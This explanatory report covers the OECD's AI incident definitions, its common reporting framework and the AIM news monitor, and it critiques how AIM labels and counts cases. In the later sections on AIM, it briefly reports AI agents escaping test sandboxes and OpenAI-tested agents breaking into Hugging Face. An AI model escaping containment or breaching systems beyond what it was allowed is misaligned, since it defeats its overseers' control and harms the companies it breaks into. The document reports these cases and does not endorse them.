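# The OECD Expert Group on AI Incidents and its common reporting framework

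## Who defined "AI incident" for the OECD, and what does the definition cover?

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) is an intergovernmental body of 38 mostly high-income countries. It gathers statistics, compares policies and writes standards, few of which are legally binding. In 2019 it adopted the OECD AI Principles, the first intergovernmental standard on artificial intelligence. Governments that want to learn from the harm AI systems do must agree on which events to count, so the OECD has been working on a shared vocabulary, with "AI incident" as its central term.

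At a workshop in Singapore in March 2022, OECD staff discussed a global incident tracker with Google, Microsoft, several banks and others. In workshops that July and August, they tested a first definition with people from the European Commission, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a European standards body and a few research institutes (Perset, Aranda and colleagues, 2023, *Stocktaking for the development of an AI incident definition*). The OECD set up an Expert Group on AI Incidents in January 2023. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) describes two workstreams, one on definitions and a reporting format and the other on a monitor (AIM) that tracks real cases in the news.

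The group's four chairs were Irina Orssich of the European Commission, Elham Tabassi of NIST, Marko Grobelnik of Slovenia's Jožef Stefan Institute, and Mark Latonero, first of the White House science office and later of the US AI Safety Institute. Countries nominated some members, international organisations sent others, and some joined by invitation, including the president of the Dutch organisation ALLAI (2023). Members also came from IBM, IKEA, UNESCO and the Responsible AI Collaborative, the non-profit behind the AI Incident Database (AIID).

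The expert group's members were all unpaid advisers. Under the OECD's (2024) terms of reference for its expert network, such groups make no official decisions and issue no guidance in the OECD's name. OECD staff drafted the papers, government delegates in the Working Party on AI Governance (AIGO) reviewed them, and AIGO's parent committee approved the definitions in March 2024.

In July 2024 the OECD joined its AI work with the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), which fifteen founding members had launched in 2020. The plan that GPAI (2024) approved that June would merge both sides' expert groups, including the incidents group, into one community. The incidents group still met in October 2024, and in March 2025 the OECD's *From deepfake scams to biased AI* named the same four co-chairs. *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* (2026), a report by The Future Society, a non-profit with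 members in the group, mentions a joint GPAI and OECD expert workshop on incidents in November 2025. Neither the merger plan nor the OECD's *AI Incidents* page gives a closing date for the group. It most likely continued inside the larger community without a formal end.

### What others meant by "incident"

Before settling on a definition, the OECD looked at how other fields define incidents. Its survey covered more than 30 standards, laws and other frameworks, according to *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024). The definitions differed considerably. In US and EU aviation rules, an incident is an occurrence, other than an accident, that affects or could affect the safety of a flight. The International Atomic Energy Agency rates nuclear events on seven levels, and calls them incidents up to level 3 and accidents from level 4. EU rules on medical devices treat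 any malfunction of a device on the market as an incident, whether or not it harms a patient.

Nearly all the frameworks started from harm, and Perset and colleagues sorted them by whether the harm had happened or only might happen. The OECD built its scheme on that distinction. It calls an event an incident if an AI system has done harm, and a hazard if the system might do harm. An event that hurts nobody can be an incident in aviation, but is at most a hazard for the OECD. The word "incident" also covers deliberate harm, such as a fake video made to ruin someone, whereas "accident", the obvious alternative, suggests that nobody meant the harm. Cybersecurity specialists often prefer "incident" for the same reason.

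The experts at first wanted a separate category for near misses. In their example, a self-driving car model on sale with a known defect was a hazard. If one of those cars failed to stop at a junction and hit nobody, that was a near miss, and if it did identifiable harm, that was an incident. They later classed near misses as hazards because they saw no objective way to determine when a hazard had come close to causing harm. This avoids many arguments about closeness. It also gives a defect known only from a test bench the same label as a car that has run a junction, although an investigator can learn much more from the second.

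### The five terms

An AI incident, for Perset and Aranda, is an event, a circumstance or a series of events. The development, use or malfunction of at least one AI system must lead, "directly or indirectly", to one or more of four kinds of harm:

- (a) injury or other harm to the health of a person or group;
- (b) disruption of the management and operation of critical infrastructure;
- (c) a violation of human rights, or a breach of legal duties that safeguard fundamental rights, labour rights or intellectual property;
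- (d) harm to property, to communities or to the environment.

The shorter version sent to AIGO in November 2022 covered events in which an AI system "caused" harm to people, property or the environment, or infringed human rights. The final text uses a looser verb than "caused" and lists more kinds of harm. Part of its wording comes from the clause on "serious incidents" in the EU's AI Act, then still a proposal. A 2023 version included the word "allegedly" in square brackets. Perset and Aranda left it out, so on a strict reading an unproven accusation is not yet an AI incident. The Future Society notes that the AIID does count alleged harm.

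The other four terms are variations on the same definition. Two cover more severe harm that has occurred, and two cover harm that has not occurred.

| Term | What has to be the case | Subset of |
|---|---|---|
| AI incident | One of the four harms has occurred | – |
| Serious AI incident | The harm is grave: a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a serious breach of rights, or serious harm to property, communities or the environment | AI incidents |
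| AI disaster | A serious AI incident disrupts the life of a community or society and may strain or exceed its own means of coping | Serious AI incidents |
| AI hazard | An AI incident could plausibly follow | – |
| Serious AI hazard | A serious AI incident or an AI disaster could plausibly follow | AI hazards |

The definition of a disaster comes from the UN's disaster-risk office and the Red Cross. Even a brief, local event qualifies if it is more than the affected community can handle.

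In the table, "irreversible" applies only to infrastructure. If an AI system blacked out a region for a week and engineers then restored everything, the blackout would not meet the infrastructure test for a serious incident. It would have to qualify another way, such as by causing a death or serious harm to a community. Otherwise it could not count as an AI disaster either, because every AI disaster must first be a serious AI incident.

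### Hard cases

Below each definition Perset and Aranda list clarifications, and most of the practical decisions are there.

In the definition, "use" includes misuse, whether deliberate or not, and any use outside the intended purpose. If a fraudster clones a voice to empty someone's bank account, the theft is an AI incident even though the system worked as its makers intended. The definition also covers harm that arises between two AI systems, including "agentic" ones, which carry out tasks with some independence.

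Harm can also arise before anyone deploys the product. Perset and Aranda give the example of a developer who trains a model on proprietary information, which could infringe copyright. The third kind of harm depends on the applicable law, so the same training run might be an AI incident in one country but lawful in another.

Most of the remaining clarifications assign harms to one of the four headings:

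- Psychological harm falls under health.
- Financial loss falls under property, and so does damage to a company's reputation.
- Damage to an individual's reputation falls under rights, together with hate speech and disinformation.

A false AI-written story about a bank and its director would therefore harm both the bank's property and the director's rights. Intellectual property also falls under both categories, with authors' rights classed as rights and industrial property, such as patents, classed as property.

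In countries that treat elections as critical infrastructure, an attack on a vote falls under the definition's second heading. Elsewhere, it falls under the fourth, as harm to a community. Anyone who compares countries by type of harm will have to allow for this difference.

Small incidents may also add up to a serious one over time, which is why the definition includes the phrase "series of events". For example, ten thousand wrongful refusals of a benefit by the same faulty model might together be a serious incident, though each might be an ordinary incident on its own.

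The published definition applies only where an AI system is involved, although participants in the early workshops had worried about that limit. They pointed to "smart contracts", programs that trade cryptocurrency on their own and can do much the same damage without using any recognised AI technique.

### One case, from near miss to disaster

In a hypothetical case, a town's waterworks uses an AI system to set the dose of a treatment chemical. The system misreads a sensor and orders a dose strong enough to make people ill, but an engineer happens to notice and cancels the order. Nobody has drunk the water, so this is a near miss and therefore an AI hazard.

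If the engineer is out of the room and the water reaches one district, giving forty people stomach cramps for a day, the event is an AI incident because it harms their health.

If one of the forty, who was already frail, dies, the event becomes a serious AI incident, even though the system and its error are the same.

Now suppose the water reaches the whole town instead of one district. Thousands fall ill on the same night, the hospital has to turn patients away, and the mayor calls for outside help. Because the town can no longer cope using its own resources, the event is an AI disaster.

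The remaining term is "serious AI hazard." The cancelled order counts as one if the dose on the screen would have been lethal, even though no one was harmed.

The definition is hardest to apply to minor harms. Suppose the water is safe but tastes bad, and some households buy bottled water for a day. Financial harm counts as harm to property, and Perset and Aranda set no minimum, so a few euros spent on bottles would make this an AI incident. Even the original near miss could become an incident if the waterworks pays a contractor to find the fault, because the bill is arguably a financial harm. A regulator who adopted the definition would probably want a minimum and would have to set one.

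### Words without thresholds

The same gap appears in three words that carry much of the weight: "indirectly", "plausibly" and "serious".

If a navigation app sends a driver down an unfamiliar street and a drunk driver hits the car, the use of an AI system has indirectly led to an injury. Few people would want that in a register of AI incidents, but nothing in the clarifications excludes it. Participants in the 2022 workshops had warned that causal chains would be hard to prove and asked for guidelines to separate what causes an incident from what nearly causes it or contributes to it, but the 2024 definitions contain no such test.

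The loose wording is defensible because some of the gravest suspected cases, such as teenagers who died by suicide after long exchanges with companion chatbots, seldom have a single provable cause. Several companies may also have contributed to one product, and confidentiality clauses often stop each of them from tracing where a fault began, according to experts whose discussion The Future Society summarised. A definition that required direct causation would miss many such cases. The OECD can use a broad definition because it aims to learn from events, not to assign liability, but a law with penalties would need a narrower one.

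The phrase "could plausibly" is harder to defend because it comes with no probability or time limit. Perset and colleagues' examples of possible hazards included poor-quality training data and a system's ability to draw conclusions without human review. A very large share of the AI systems now in use have one or the other. In the same survey, they had suggested a stricter test for serious hazards, a "high probability" of a serious incident. The 2024 paper replaced this with "could plausibly", the same words it uses for ordinary hazards. The number of AI hazards counted therefore depends heavily on who decides what is plausible.

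Perset and Aranda state that each jurisdiction may define "serious" differently, and they leave the matter for further discussion. Death is the only harm that clearly qualifies. The 2023 survey explains why the experts had trouble going further. A severity scale without numbers is vague and subjective, but numerical thresholds will look arbitrary. The same loss in US dollars may be ruinous in one country and minor in another.

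The OECD's general reason for leaving the definitions so open was that legal systems differ. It wanted terms that countries could share while each decided which incidents and hazards to deal with. The OECD cannot bind its members on this subject, and they include both the United States and much of the EU, so delegates would probably not have agreed on any other kind of definition. But the 2023 survey had set the goal of clear criteria that would put similar events in the same category. The four kinds of harm help considerably with this, but the severity levels don't. Two governments could adopt the OECD's text word for word and still publish counts of serious incidents that can't sensibly be compared.

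Experts were still complaining about definitions well after the paper came out. In December 2025, 36 people from governments, companies, universities and civil society discussed serious AI incidents at a closed meeting in London. According to The Future Society, which helped to run the meeting, participants described a "moving boundary" in which reporting duties, depending on the statute or framework, either miss early warnings or collect so much irrelevant information that the warnings are hard to find. They were discussing definitions in general, and the OECD has taken a position on two of their three disputes. It includes deliberate misuse, and it also records events that caused no harm, but under a separate name.

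The third dispute concerns slow, diffuse effects, such as job losses from automation. Some participants saw these as the normal working of the technology, and others saw them as reportable harms. The OECD's text could support either side. "Circumstance" and "harm to communities" are broad enough to cover mass unemployment in a town, but Perset and Aranda never mention that case.

They presented their wording as provisional. Each of the five definitions is headed "draft definition", the text below four of them uses the term "working definition", and the OECD's page for *Defining AI incidents and related terms* lists it as a working paper. Participants in the 2022 workshops had asked the OECD to test any definition on real cases and then revisit it. In the 2025 paper on reporting, Perset and colleagues repeated the definitions of incident and hazard almost word for word, without calling them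 drafts, and based the reporting framework on them.

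## What does a report under the common framework contain?

The common reporting framework is a list of 29 fields for describing an AI incident or hazard, seven of them mandatory. Countries and organisations can build their own reporting forms around it. GPAI approved the framework by written procedure on 13 December 2024, and the OECD published it on 28 February 2025.

### How the OECD chose the fields

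Perset and colleagues drew on four existing sources: the OECD's 2022 framework for classifying AI systems, the OECD's portal on product recalls, the OECD's AIM, and the AIID, which labels its cases under two classification schemes. These sources list 168 criteria in total, which the OECD reduced to 88 candidates, presumably by merging duplicates.

Perset and colleagues kept the ten candidates that appeared in at least three of the four sources. These include the country, the industry and the affected stakeholders. They then added 19 others for details that the ten missed, such as who is submitting the report and how large the harm was.

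The test for the ten criteria is weaker than it looks, because any criterion that passed it already appeared in at least two of the OECD's own products. The other 19 criteria, about two thirds of the list, passed no numerical test. According to the OECD's blog post on the framework, feedback from policymakers and AI experts also shaped the selection. The selection cut technical detail the most, keeping only four of the 25 candidate criteria on training data and AI models.

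### The 29 fields

Perset and colleagues grouped the fields into eight "dimensions", and all seven mandatory fields are in the first two.

| Dimension | Mandatory fields | Optional fields |
|---|---|---|
| Incident metadata | Title; description; how the AI system is related to the incident; submitter; supporting material | Date of first known occurrence; country; name and version of the system; organisation that developed or deployed it |
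| Harm details | Severity; harm type | Quantity of harm; unintended or wrongful use |
| People and planet | – | Affected stakeholders; effects on human rights; OECD AI Principles concerned |
| Economic context | – | Industry; business function; link to critical infrastructure; breadth of deployment |
| Data and input | – | Link to the training data |
| AI model | – | Link to the model; usage rights; link to the interaction of several AI systems |
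| Task and output | – | Task; highest level of autonomy |
| Other information | – | Action taken; steps to reproduce the incident; anything else |

Reporters answer most questions by ticking options in a fixed list, which makes reports easier to compare, and some questions have room for a short explanation. Reporters choose a severity level, from hazard to disaster. The list of harm types has seven options and an "other", so it divides harm more finely than the definition, which has four kinds. Psychological and reputational harm each have their own box, so a reporter doesn't need to know which legal heading they fall under. Reporters in every country would probably tick the same box for an attack on an election, because the form puts "public interest" and critical infrastructure together.

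*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared twelve forms for reporting faults in AI systems. The OECD's form covers 21 kinds of information, more than any of the others, but has only seven required fields. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, has a form that covers 17 kinds and has 18 to 20 required fields.

### Six links between the system and the incident

The mandatory field on how the AI system is related to the incident has six options, and reporters tick all that apply. Perset and colleagues, who also provide the examples below, class the first three options as direct involvement and the rest as indirect.

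- **Direct cause:** a self-driving car misinterprets road signals and causes a collision.
- **Contributing factor:** a traffic-management system optimises the flow wrongly and adds to congestion during an emergency response.
- **Failure to act:** a fraud-detection system misses suspicious transactions, and someone loses money.
- **Overreliance and intentional misuse:** a physician accepts a wrong treatment that a diagnostic tool suggested, or someone uses a facial recognition system built for security to watch people without their consent.
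- **Human error:** a data scientist trains a model on flawed data, an operator misinterprets its recommendations, or a driver unaware of a collision stops an autonomous vehicle from changing lanes to avoid it.
- **Failure to comply with legal frameworks:** a system works as intended but violates data protection law.

With these options, a reporter can record that an AI system was one of several causes, which the definition alone does not provide for. But there is no minimum contribution, so the navigation app in the drunk-driver example could still count as a contributing factor.

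Some of the boundaries between categories are also unclear. The physician who trusts a bad suggestion is in the same category as the person who spies on strangers, although better training might help the physician and would not prevent the spying. The physician's case could also fit under direct causes, since the bad suggestion was an erroneous output, which is how Perset and colleagues describe a direct cause. An analyst could separate some of these cases using the field on wrongful use, but that field is optional.

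### A sample report: the fake Brad Pitt

The OECD's blog post opens with a romance scam in which a woman gave fraudsters €830,000. They used AI-generated images and deepfake videos, which imitate real people, to convince her that she was in touch with the actor Brad Pitt.

The BBC's *French woman duped by AI Brad Pitt faces mockery online* (2025) gives more of the detail a reporter would need. The scammers first contacted the woman, a 53-year-old interior designer, on Instagram in February 2023. They sent pictures of Pitt in a hospital bed and asked for money for cancer treatment. When she grew suspicious, they sent a fake news report with an AI-generated presenter. She broke off the relationship in June 2024. By then the scammers had her whole divorce settlement of €775,000. The French broadcaster TF1 reported that she had since tried three times to take her own life.

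A researcher who had read this coverage might fill in the form as follows. Asterisks mark the mandatory fields, and the table omits some optional ones.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Title* | Scammers use AI images of Brad Pitt to defraud French woman |
| Description* | Scammers posing as the actor sent a woman AI-generated photos and video and asked for money. She transferred €830,000. |
| Link to the AI system* | Overreliance and intentional misuse (malicious use) |
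| Submitter* | Researcher, with email address; no part in the incident but partial knowledge of it |
| Supporting material* | Links to press coverage |
| Severity* | Serious incident |
| Harm type* | Economic/property; psychological |
| Date of first known occurrence | February 2023 |
| Country | France |
| Name and version of the system | Blank |
| Developer or deployer | Developer unknown; the scammers deployed it |
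| Quantity of harm | €830,000 |
| Wrongful use | Yes, fraud by impersonation |
| Affected stakeholders | Consumer |
| Task | Content generation |
| Highest level of autonomy | None; people chose and sent the images |
| Action taken | Other: police investigation |

The title, description, sum of money and misuse are straightforward to report. Some reporters would also tick "contributing factor", since the scammers relied on flattery and ordinary text messages too.

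The date is ambiguous because "first known occurrence" could mean the first message, the first AI-generated picture or the first payment. In the AIID, *Incident 901* is dated 12 January 2025, when TF1 broadcast the story, almost two years after the first contact. The AIID's editors could enter only "deepfake technology" as the system and "deepfake technology developers" as its maker.

Reporters could also disagree about the types of harm. The AIM entry *AI Deepfakes Fuel Sophisticated Online Scams in France* (2025) covers this scam along with other online fraud in France. Its labels include the two types of harm in the sample, as well as reputational harm and harm to human rights. The reputational harm label is defensible, since the scammers used Pitt's face and the AIID lists him among those harmed.

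Severity takes the most judgement. Nobody died, so the answer depends on whether the harm to the woman's property or health was "serious", a word that Perset and Aranda left open to interpretation. The loss of €830,000 would be minor for a bank, but it left her with nothing. Her suicide attempts point to serious harm to her health. The online mockery that followed TF1's broadcast can't explain them, because the broadcast itself reported them. "Serious incident" is therefore the better answer. A reporter who knew only the OECD's account, which mentions "financial and emotional tolls", could reasonably have ticked "incident".

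The form also accepts more than one answer on severity. A serious incident is also an incident, so a careful reporter might tick both boxes, and whoever compiled the statistics would have to decide how to count the report.

### What a valid report can leave out

A report with only the seven mandatory fields is valid, so it may omit the date, the country and the names of the AI system and its developer. Ten people could report the same fault in the same chatbot, and the authority that received their reports might be unable to connect them. The descriptions will often mention the product, but free text is harder to search and count than a separate field.

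Perset and colleagues kept the mandatory list short to make it easier for anyone to report, and because they expected others to adapt it. An authority may make more fields mandatory to suit its own purposes. It could, for instance, require companies to name the product and version but let members of the public leave that field blank.

This is a good reason to leave the names of the system and its developer optional. The victim of the Brad Pitt scam could not have known either, so she could not have filed a report if the form had required them. But almost any reporter can at least estimate the date and the country, so it is a poor reason to leave those optional. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) mentions the simple remedy of having reporters mark a date as known, estimated or unknown. Security researchers who tried early versions of FLARE-AI,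 a reporting tool built by Longpre and colleagues, also wanted an "unknown" option. With one, the OECD could have made all four fields mandatory without excluding anybody.

FLARE-AI also collects more detail without lengthening the form for everyone. It has six required fields, and the reporter's early answers determine which of up to 30 fields appear. For example, a question about malicious actors appears only if malicious use is plausible.

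Even a complete OECD report would often lack the detail an investigation needs. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists the key evidence as activity logs, details of the system and information about its tools. The OECD framework has no field for logs, although a reporter could attach them as supporting material. Sidhu and colleagues found that the European Commission's draft form identifies the product more precisely, by serial or batch number and software version, while the OECD's collects more information about how people were using the system.

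They also found that the Commission accepts a likely cause at first and expects the root cause in a final report, while the OECD's fields don't distinguish between early and final reports. Someone writing on the day of an accident therefore faces the same questions about training data and model failures as someone who has spent months investigating it.

### Who reports, to whom and by when

The framework has no rules on who must report, which body receives the report, how soon it is due, who may see it, or what happens to a company that does not report. Some statutes settle these questions for the cases they cover, but otherwise they are undecided. Experience in other industries suggests that they matter at least as much as the fields in the report.

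Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, examined reporting in nine safety-critical US industries, including aviation, rail, nuclear power and pesticides, and identified seven choices that designers of a reporting system face. The OECD has clearly made two of them. Its framework accepts reports of rights violations as well as safety failures, unlike most of the systems in the study, and reports of hazards as well as actual harm.

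One open choice is what the reports are for. An authority may want to learn from mistakes or to hold someone responsible for them, and Wei and Heim found that few systems do both. People who expect a fine tend not to volunteer information. To avoid this problem in US aviation, NASA, which does not regulate airlines, runs the voluntary reporting system. NASA removes the names, and the regulator can use the reports for enforcement only in exceptional cases. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975.

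The US rail regulator copied this system, also with NASA in charge, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies took part, so confidentiality was evidently not enough to persuade most of them. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would be more willing to take part, because the developers compete hard and already withhold information about their models and training data.

Individuals often stay silent for fear of reprisals, so confidentiality matters to them. The OECD's form requires information about the submitter, including an email address, and is not one of the three forms in Longpre and colleagues' survey that allow anonymous reports. Contact details let an authority follow up, but an employee who wants to report an employer's product would need a promise of confidentiality, which the framework does not offer.

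Legal duties to report can work if they are precise. Wei and Heim cite research on US states that required companies to report data breaches to the attorney general, where complaints about identity theft fell by 10.1% on average. Some states exempted encrypted data, and companies there did not report breaches even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. An authority that made the OECD's fields a legal duty without defining "serious" would give companies a similar way to avoid reporting.

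The number of reports depends partly on who receives them. In a European Commission poll that Wei and Heim cite, 81% of consumers with a product problem had told the retailer or service provider, and only 10% had told a government agency. A government form for AI incidents would probably miss most cases unless companies passed on what their customers told them. A common format would help companies do that. Without one, US cybersecurity has ended up with at least 45 reporting requirements, some of them overlapping, across 22 federal agencies.

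In January 2025, Ren Bin Lee Dixon and Heather Frase of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, proposed a list of contents similar to the OECD's. Frase had also contributed to the OECD's framework. Their list includes the type of incident, the harm, technical data, the people affected and the circumstances. They went further than the OECD by designing it for mandatory reporting, alongside voluntary and citizen reports, and by recommending an independent agency to find out what a reporter cannot know at the time.

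The Brad Pitt scam illustrates the need for all of these. If only AI developers had to report incidents, this one would probably have gone unreported, because the company whose software made the pictures may never have learned of the fraud. The victim, her bank or the police would have had to report it, and an investigator with legal powers might then have been able to fill in the name of the system.

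## How does the OECD's monitor find and classify cases, and what can its numbers show?

The AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) is a public website that uses software to collect, label and summarise AI incidents and hazards from the news. The expert group began it with support from the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, and its first phase started in 2023. The OECD describes AIM as a "reality check" on whether its definitions and reporting framework work in practice. AIM started with news reports because many other incidents never become public.

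Until November 2024, AIM sorted the news with older machine-learning techniques. It now uses large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, and the OECD is relabelling earlier cases with the new method.

### From 150,000 articles to a few dozen entries

The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes how the monitor (AIM) finds and classifies cases. AIM uses Event Registry, a news platform that processes more than 150,000 articles a day, groups articles about the same happening into an "event" and tags each event by subject. AIM retrieves the events with AI-related tags, such as "generative AI", "self-driving car" or "facial recognition". That leaves about 1,000 events a day, most of which have nothing to do with harm. The retrieved events then go through four steps.

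1. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, reads a summary of each event and discards those that seem unrelated to any incident or hazard. The larger GPT-4o checks the rest and labels each one as an incident, a hazard or unrelated.
2. The same models label every article within the event, this time from the text of the article. The event takes whichever label is most common among its articles. If the models first called it an incident but then label two of its three articles as hazards, it becomes a hazard. If no article fits either label, the event drops out.
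3. Another OpenAI model, o3-mini, writes a title, a summary and other details, including the type of harm, the country and the people affected. It works from three articles by different outlets, which AIM picks by each outlet's ranking in its own country.
4. AIM looks for existing entries on the same case. It turns the new summary into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and finds the ten existing summaries with the highest cosine similarity to it. This measure depends on the angle between two such lists and reaches 1 when they point in the same direction. The o3-mini model then decides whether the new event belongs with any of the ten. If it doesn't, AIM creates a new entry.

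The vote in the second step can correct a label that was based on a poor summary, but the labels are not independent. If ten newspapers print the same agency report, a misleading sentence in it can cause all ten articles to be labelled wrongly.

The process runs every day on events from one to four days earlier. An event can gain articles for four days, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to form a separate event. AIM also writes the summary and details only once, when it creates the entry. If an injured person dies a week later, the original entry will still describe an injury, and the death may well get a separate entry.

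The current system seems to differ from this description. AIM prints a short explanation of the label beside each entry. In late 2026, many of these explanations discussed two further labels, "complementary information" and "beneficial use", that are not in the OECD's description of the method. The description may also be out of date about the models, since OpenAI had released all three by early 2025.

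### How fast the list grows

The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* held about 19,533 entries on 2 December 2026. The OECD puts the number of new cases at about 10 a day in one place and 30 a day in another. Copies of the list from earlier in the year help decide between these figures.

| Date in 2026 | Total entries | Average added per day since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| 28 February | 13,664 | – |
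| 12 November | 18,935 | 20.5 |
| 2 December | 19,533 | 29.9 |

Thirty cases a day is right for late November, but the average since February is about 21. Ten is too low for either period and is probably an older figure. These rates are approximate because relabelling old cases could also have changed the total.

More than a third of the entries in AIM were hazards, which involve possible harm but no actual harm. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring*, published in April 2026, counted 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards.

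### Do the labels fit the OECD's definitions?

The list of 2 December included 17 entries dated the day before, 11 labelled as incidents and six as hazards. Most of the incident labels seem justified. For example, AI-generated photos had started false rumours about two South Korean actors, and the OECD counts damage to a person's reputation as a harm.

One incident label is harder to defend. AIM had merged a story about hackers who used AI to break into Canadian government networks with one about a UK test in which OpenAI's GPT-6 models broke into a simulated company network. The Canadian attack disrupted public services and clearly qualifies as an incident. But AIM's explanation for the label was based on the test, which it said "demonstrates realized harm from AI use". The test harmed nobody, because the simulated network held no real company's property. Under the OECD's definition, the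 test was at most a hazard, since models with this ability could plausibly break into a real network.

On the same day, AIM labelled a forecast as a hazard. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had warned that superintelligent AI could reduce the value of the world's assets by up to $500 trillion. A hazard has to be an event or circumstance involving an AI system, and a forecast is not such an event. "Circumstance" could perhaps cover the development of advanced AI in general, but then any credible warning about AI would count, and the number of hazards would depend on how often people issued warnings.

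The third case was a plan by Nvidia and SpaceX to launch a data centre into orbit by 2027. AIM classified it as a hazard because of space debris, the difficulty of cooling the machines, and loans secured on hardware that nobody could reach. This label looks wrong, because a satellite full of ordinary computers would carry the same risks. The OECD also defines an AI system as one that infers from its input how to generate outputs, and a rack of processors doesn't do that until someone runs a model on it.

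The other four hazards that day were also warnings or forecasts, from Denmark's central bank, a British financial regulator, the credit-rating agency Fitch and the army of Bangladesh. None of the six hazards was a near miss, although the experts had deliberately included near misses in this category. One day is a small sample, but the OECD's list from November is similar. Its hazards included a forecast of job losses in Germany, Microsoft's lobbying over data-centre parts and Norway's limits on new data centres. Journalists seldom hear about a fault that an engineer caught in time, so a regulator who wants early warnings of specific faults will find few in AIM.

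Some labels contradict the definitions more directly. In February 2026 Ford recalled about 4.4 million vehicles because a software defect could disable the lights and brakes of a trailer. The OECD's monitor recorded no injury but classified the recall as an incident, on the grounds that the fault had led to "a safety risk and potential harm". The experts had used a car on sale with a known defect as their example of a hazard. It also isn't clear that the trailer software was an AI system, since the monitor's explanation describes it as "an AI system or advanced software".

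AIM has also labelled some job losses from automation as incidents, although Perset and Aranda left open whether they should count. These include layoffs at the payments company Block and the airline Qantas, and the dismissal of a graphic designer whose job AI tools had made redundant. AIM's explanation for the designer's case cited a violation of labour rights, although a court in Rome had found the dismissal lawful. The label might still be justified for a different reason, if the designer's lost income counts as financial harm.

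AIM also counts some harm that is only alleged, although a strict reading of the definition excludes it. When parents in eight US states sued Google over its Gemini tools in schools, AIM counted the lawsuit as an incident because it described "realized harm (or at least alleged harm)".

AIM generally labelled the 2026 cases of AI agents leaving their test environments as incidents. It did so in the OECD's *AI Models Escape Sandboxes, Launch Cyberattacks and Breach Security* (2026), even though some of the attacks had caused no damage.

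These examples show the kinds of mistake AIM makes, but not how common they are. The OECD warns that AIM may contain errors and omissions and that it does not verify the news reports. The OECD's account of the method gives no error rate for the labels, and no outside study seems to have measured one. MIT publishes more about a similar tool, which uses a language model to rate the harm in AIID cases. According to MIT's *Harm Taxonomy*, the tool's ratings match a consensus of human experts about as closely as two experts' ratings match each other. MIT has not yet published the study behind that statement, but the OECD could run the same kind of test on a few hundred AIM entries.

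### One break-in, several entries

AIM is about ten times the size of the AIID, where people review each case. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* gives 1,460 incidents for the AIID and 14,530 incidents and hazards for AIM. AIM's total is higher partly because it covers more incidents, drawing on news from many countries and adding cases without waiting for anyone to submit them. The total also includes hazards, and it counts some cases more than once.

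In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1604* treats this as one incident. It has 12 reports attached, a named editor, and notes that follow the story from early July to late September. AIM created at least four entries on the break-in within eight days:

- 21 July: OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026)
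- 25 July: OECD's *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026)
- 28 July: OECD's *OpenAI Rogue AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face and Modal Labs Customer* (2026)
- 28 July: OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Testing Environment, Breach Hugging Face and Other Platforms* (2026)

Some new facts emerged on the two later dates, such as which other companies were affected, but the case was the same. More entries followed in August, including the OECD's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face* (2026), which concerns the company's response. The four-day limit on adding articles probably explains much of this repetition, but not the two entries of 28 July, which the merging step should have combined. A case that stays in the news for months can therefore add far more to AIM's total than an equally harmful one covered for only a day.

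AIM can also wrongly combine separate cases into one entry, as it did with the British test and the Canadian attack. The Canadian attack also had its own entry on the same day, so AIM counted it twice. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* warns researchers about such composite entries and notes that the AIID also sometimes groups closely related events under one title. Neither total is an exact count of separate events, although an AIID reader can see which editor made the decision.

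The AIID also accepts a wider range of evidence, including legal filings, academic articles and social media posts, but its weakness is its small scale. It held 759 incidents in September 2024, according to *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025). Two years later, the AI Incident Database's *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database* showed an incident numbered 1,697, which works out to a little over one new case a day.

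### More cases, but not a larger share of the news

In January, at AAAI, a large AI research conference, the OECD (2026) reported that the number of AI incidents in the news was rising while their share of all AI-related events remained stable. On AIM's home page, the OECD states that the share has fallen. The two statements may cover different periods, but both are compatible with a rising count.

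Suppose Event Registry finds 1,000 AI events in a day and 20 of them are incidents or hazards, a share of 2%. If it finds 40 among 2,000 events a year later, the count has doubled and the share is unchanged. If it finds 40 among 4,000 instead, the share has fallen to 1% even though the count has doubled. The total includes product launches, stock prices and political speeches, so a wave of stock-market news about AI companies would lower the share even if there were just as many incidents and hazards.

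The same caution applies to comparisons between types of harm. In *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, published on 16 February 2026, the OECD sorted AIM's data into 14 themes, including synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks, privacy and health. It then tracked each theme's share of the coverage and found that some shares rose, some fell and others fluctuated. A theme's share can fall even as its number of cases grows. If cases about self-driving cars went from 20 out of 100 to 40 out of 400, their number would double but their share would halve.

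Neither the count nor the share measures how often AI systems do harm. That would require a reasonably complete record of harmful events and a measure of use, such as the number of journeys by self-driving cars or conversations with chatbots, and AIM has neither. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insurance for AI agents, describes two opposite distortions in the AIID that would affect any collection based on the news. Public interest in AI brings more reports, so the count rises even if the rate of harm doesn't. As AI becomes routine, failures become less newsworthy, so more go unreported. According to the paper, the second effect is probably much stronger.

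A fall in reports is therefore hard to interpret. TIME reported that AIID cases of AI-generated misinformation and of discrimination fell in 2025, while cases of malicious use had risen eightfold since 2022. The fall in misinformation cases might mean that there was less misinformation, or that journalists had become less likely to report on another fake picture.

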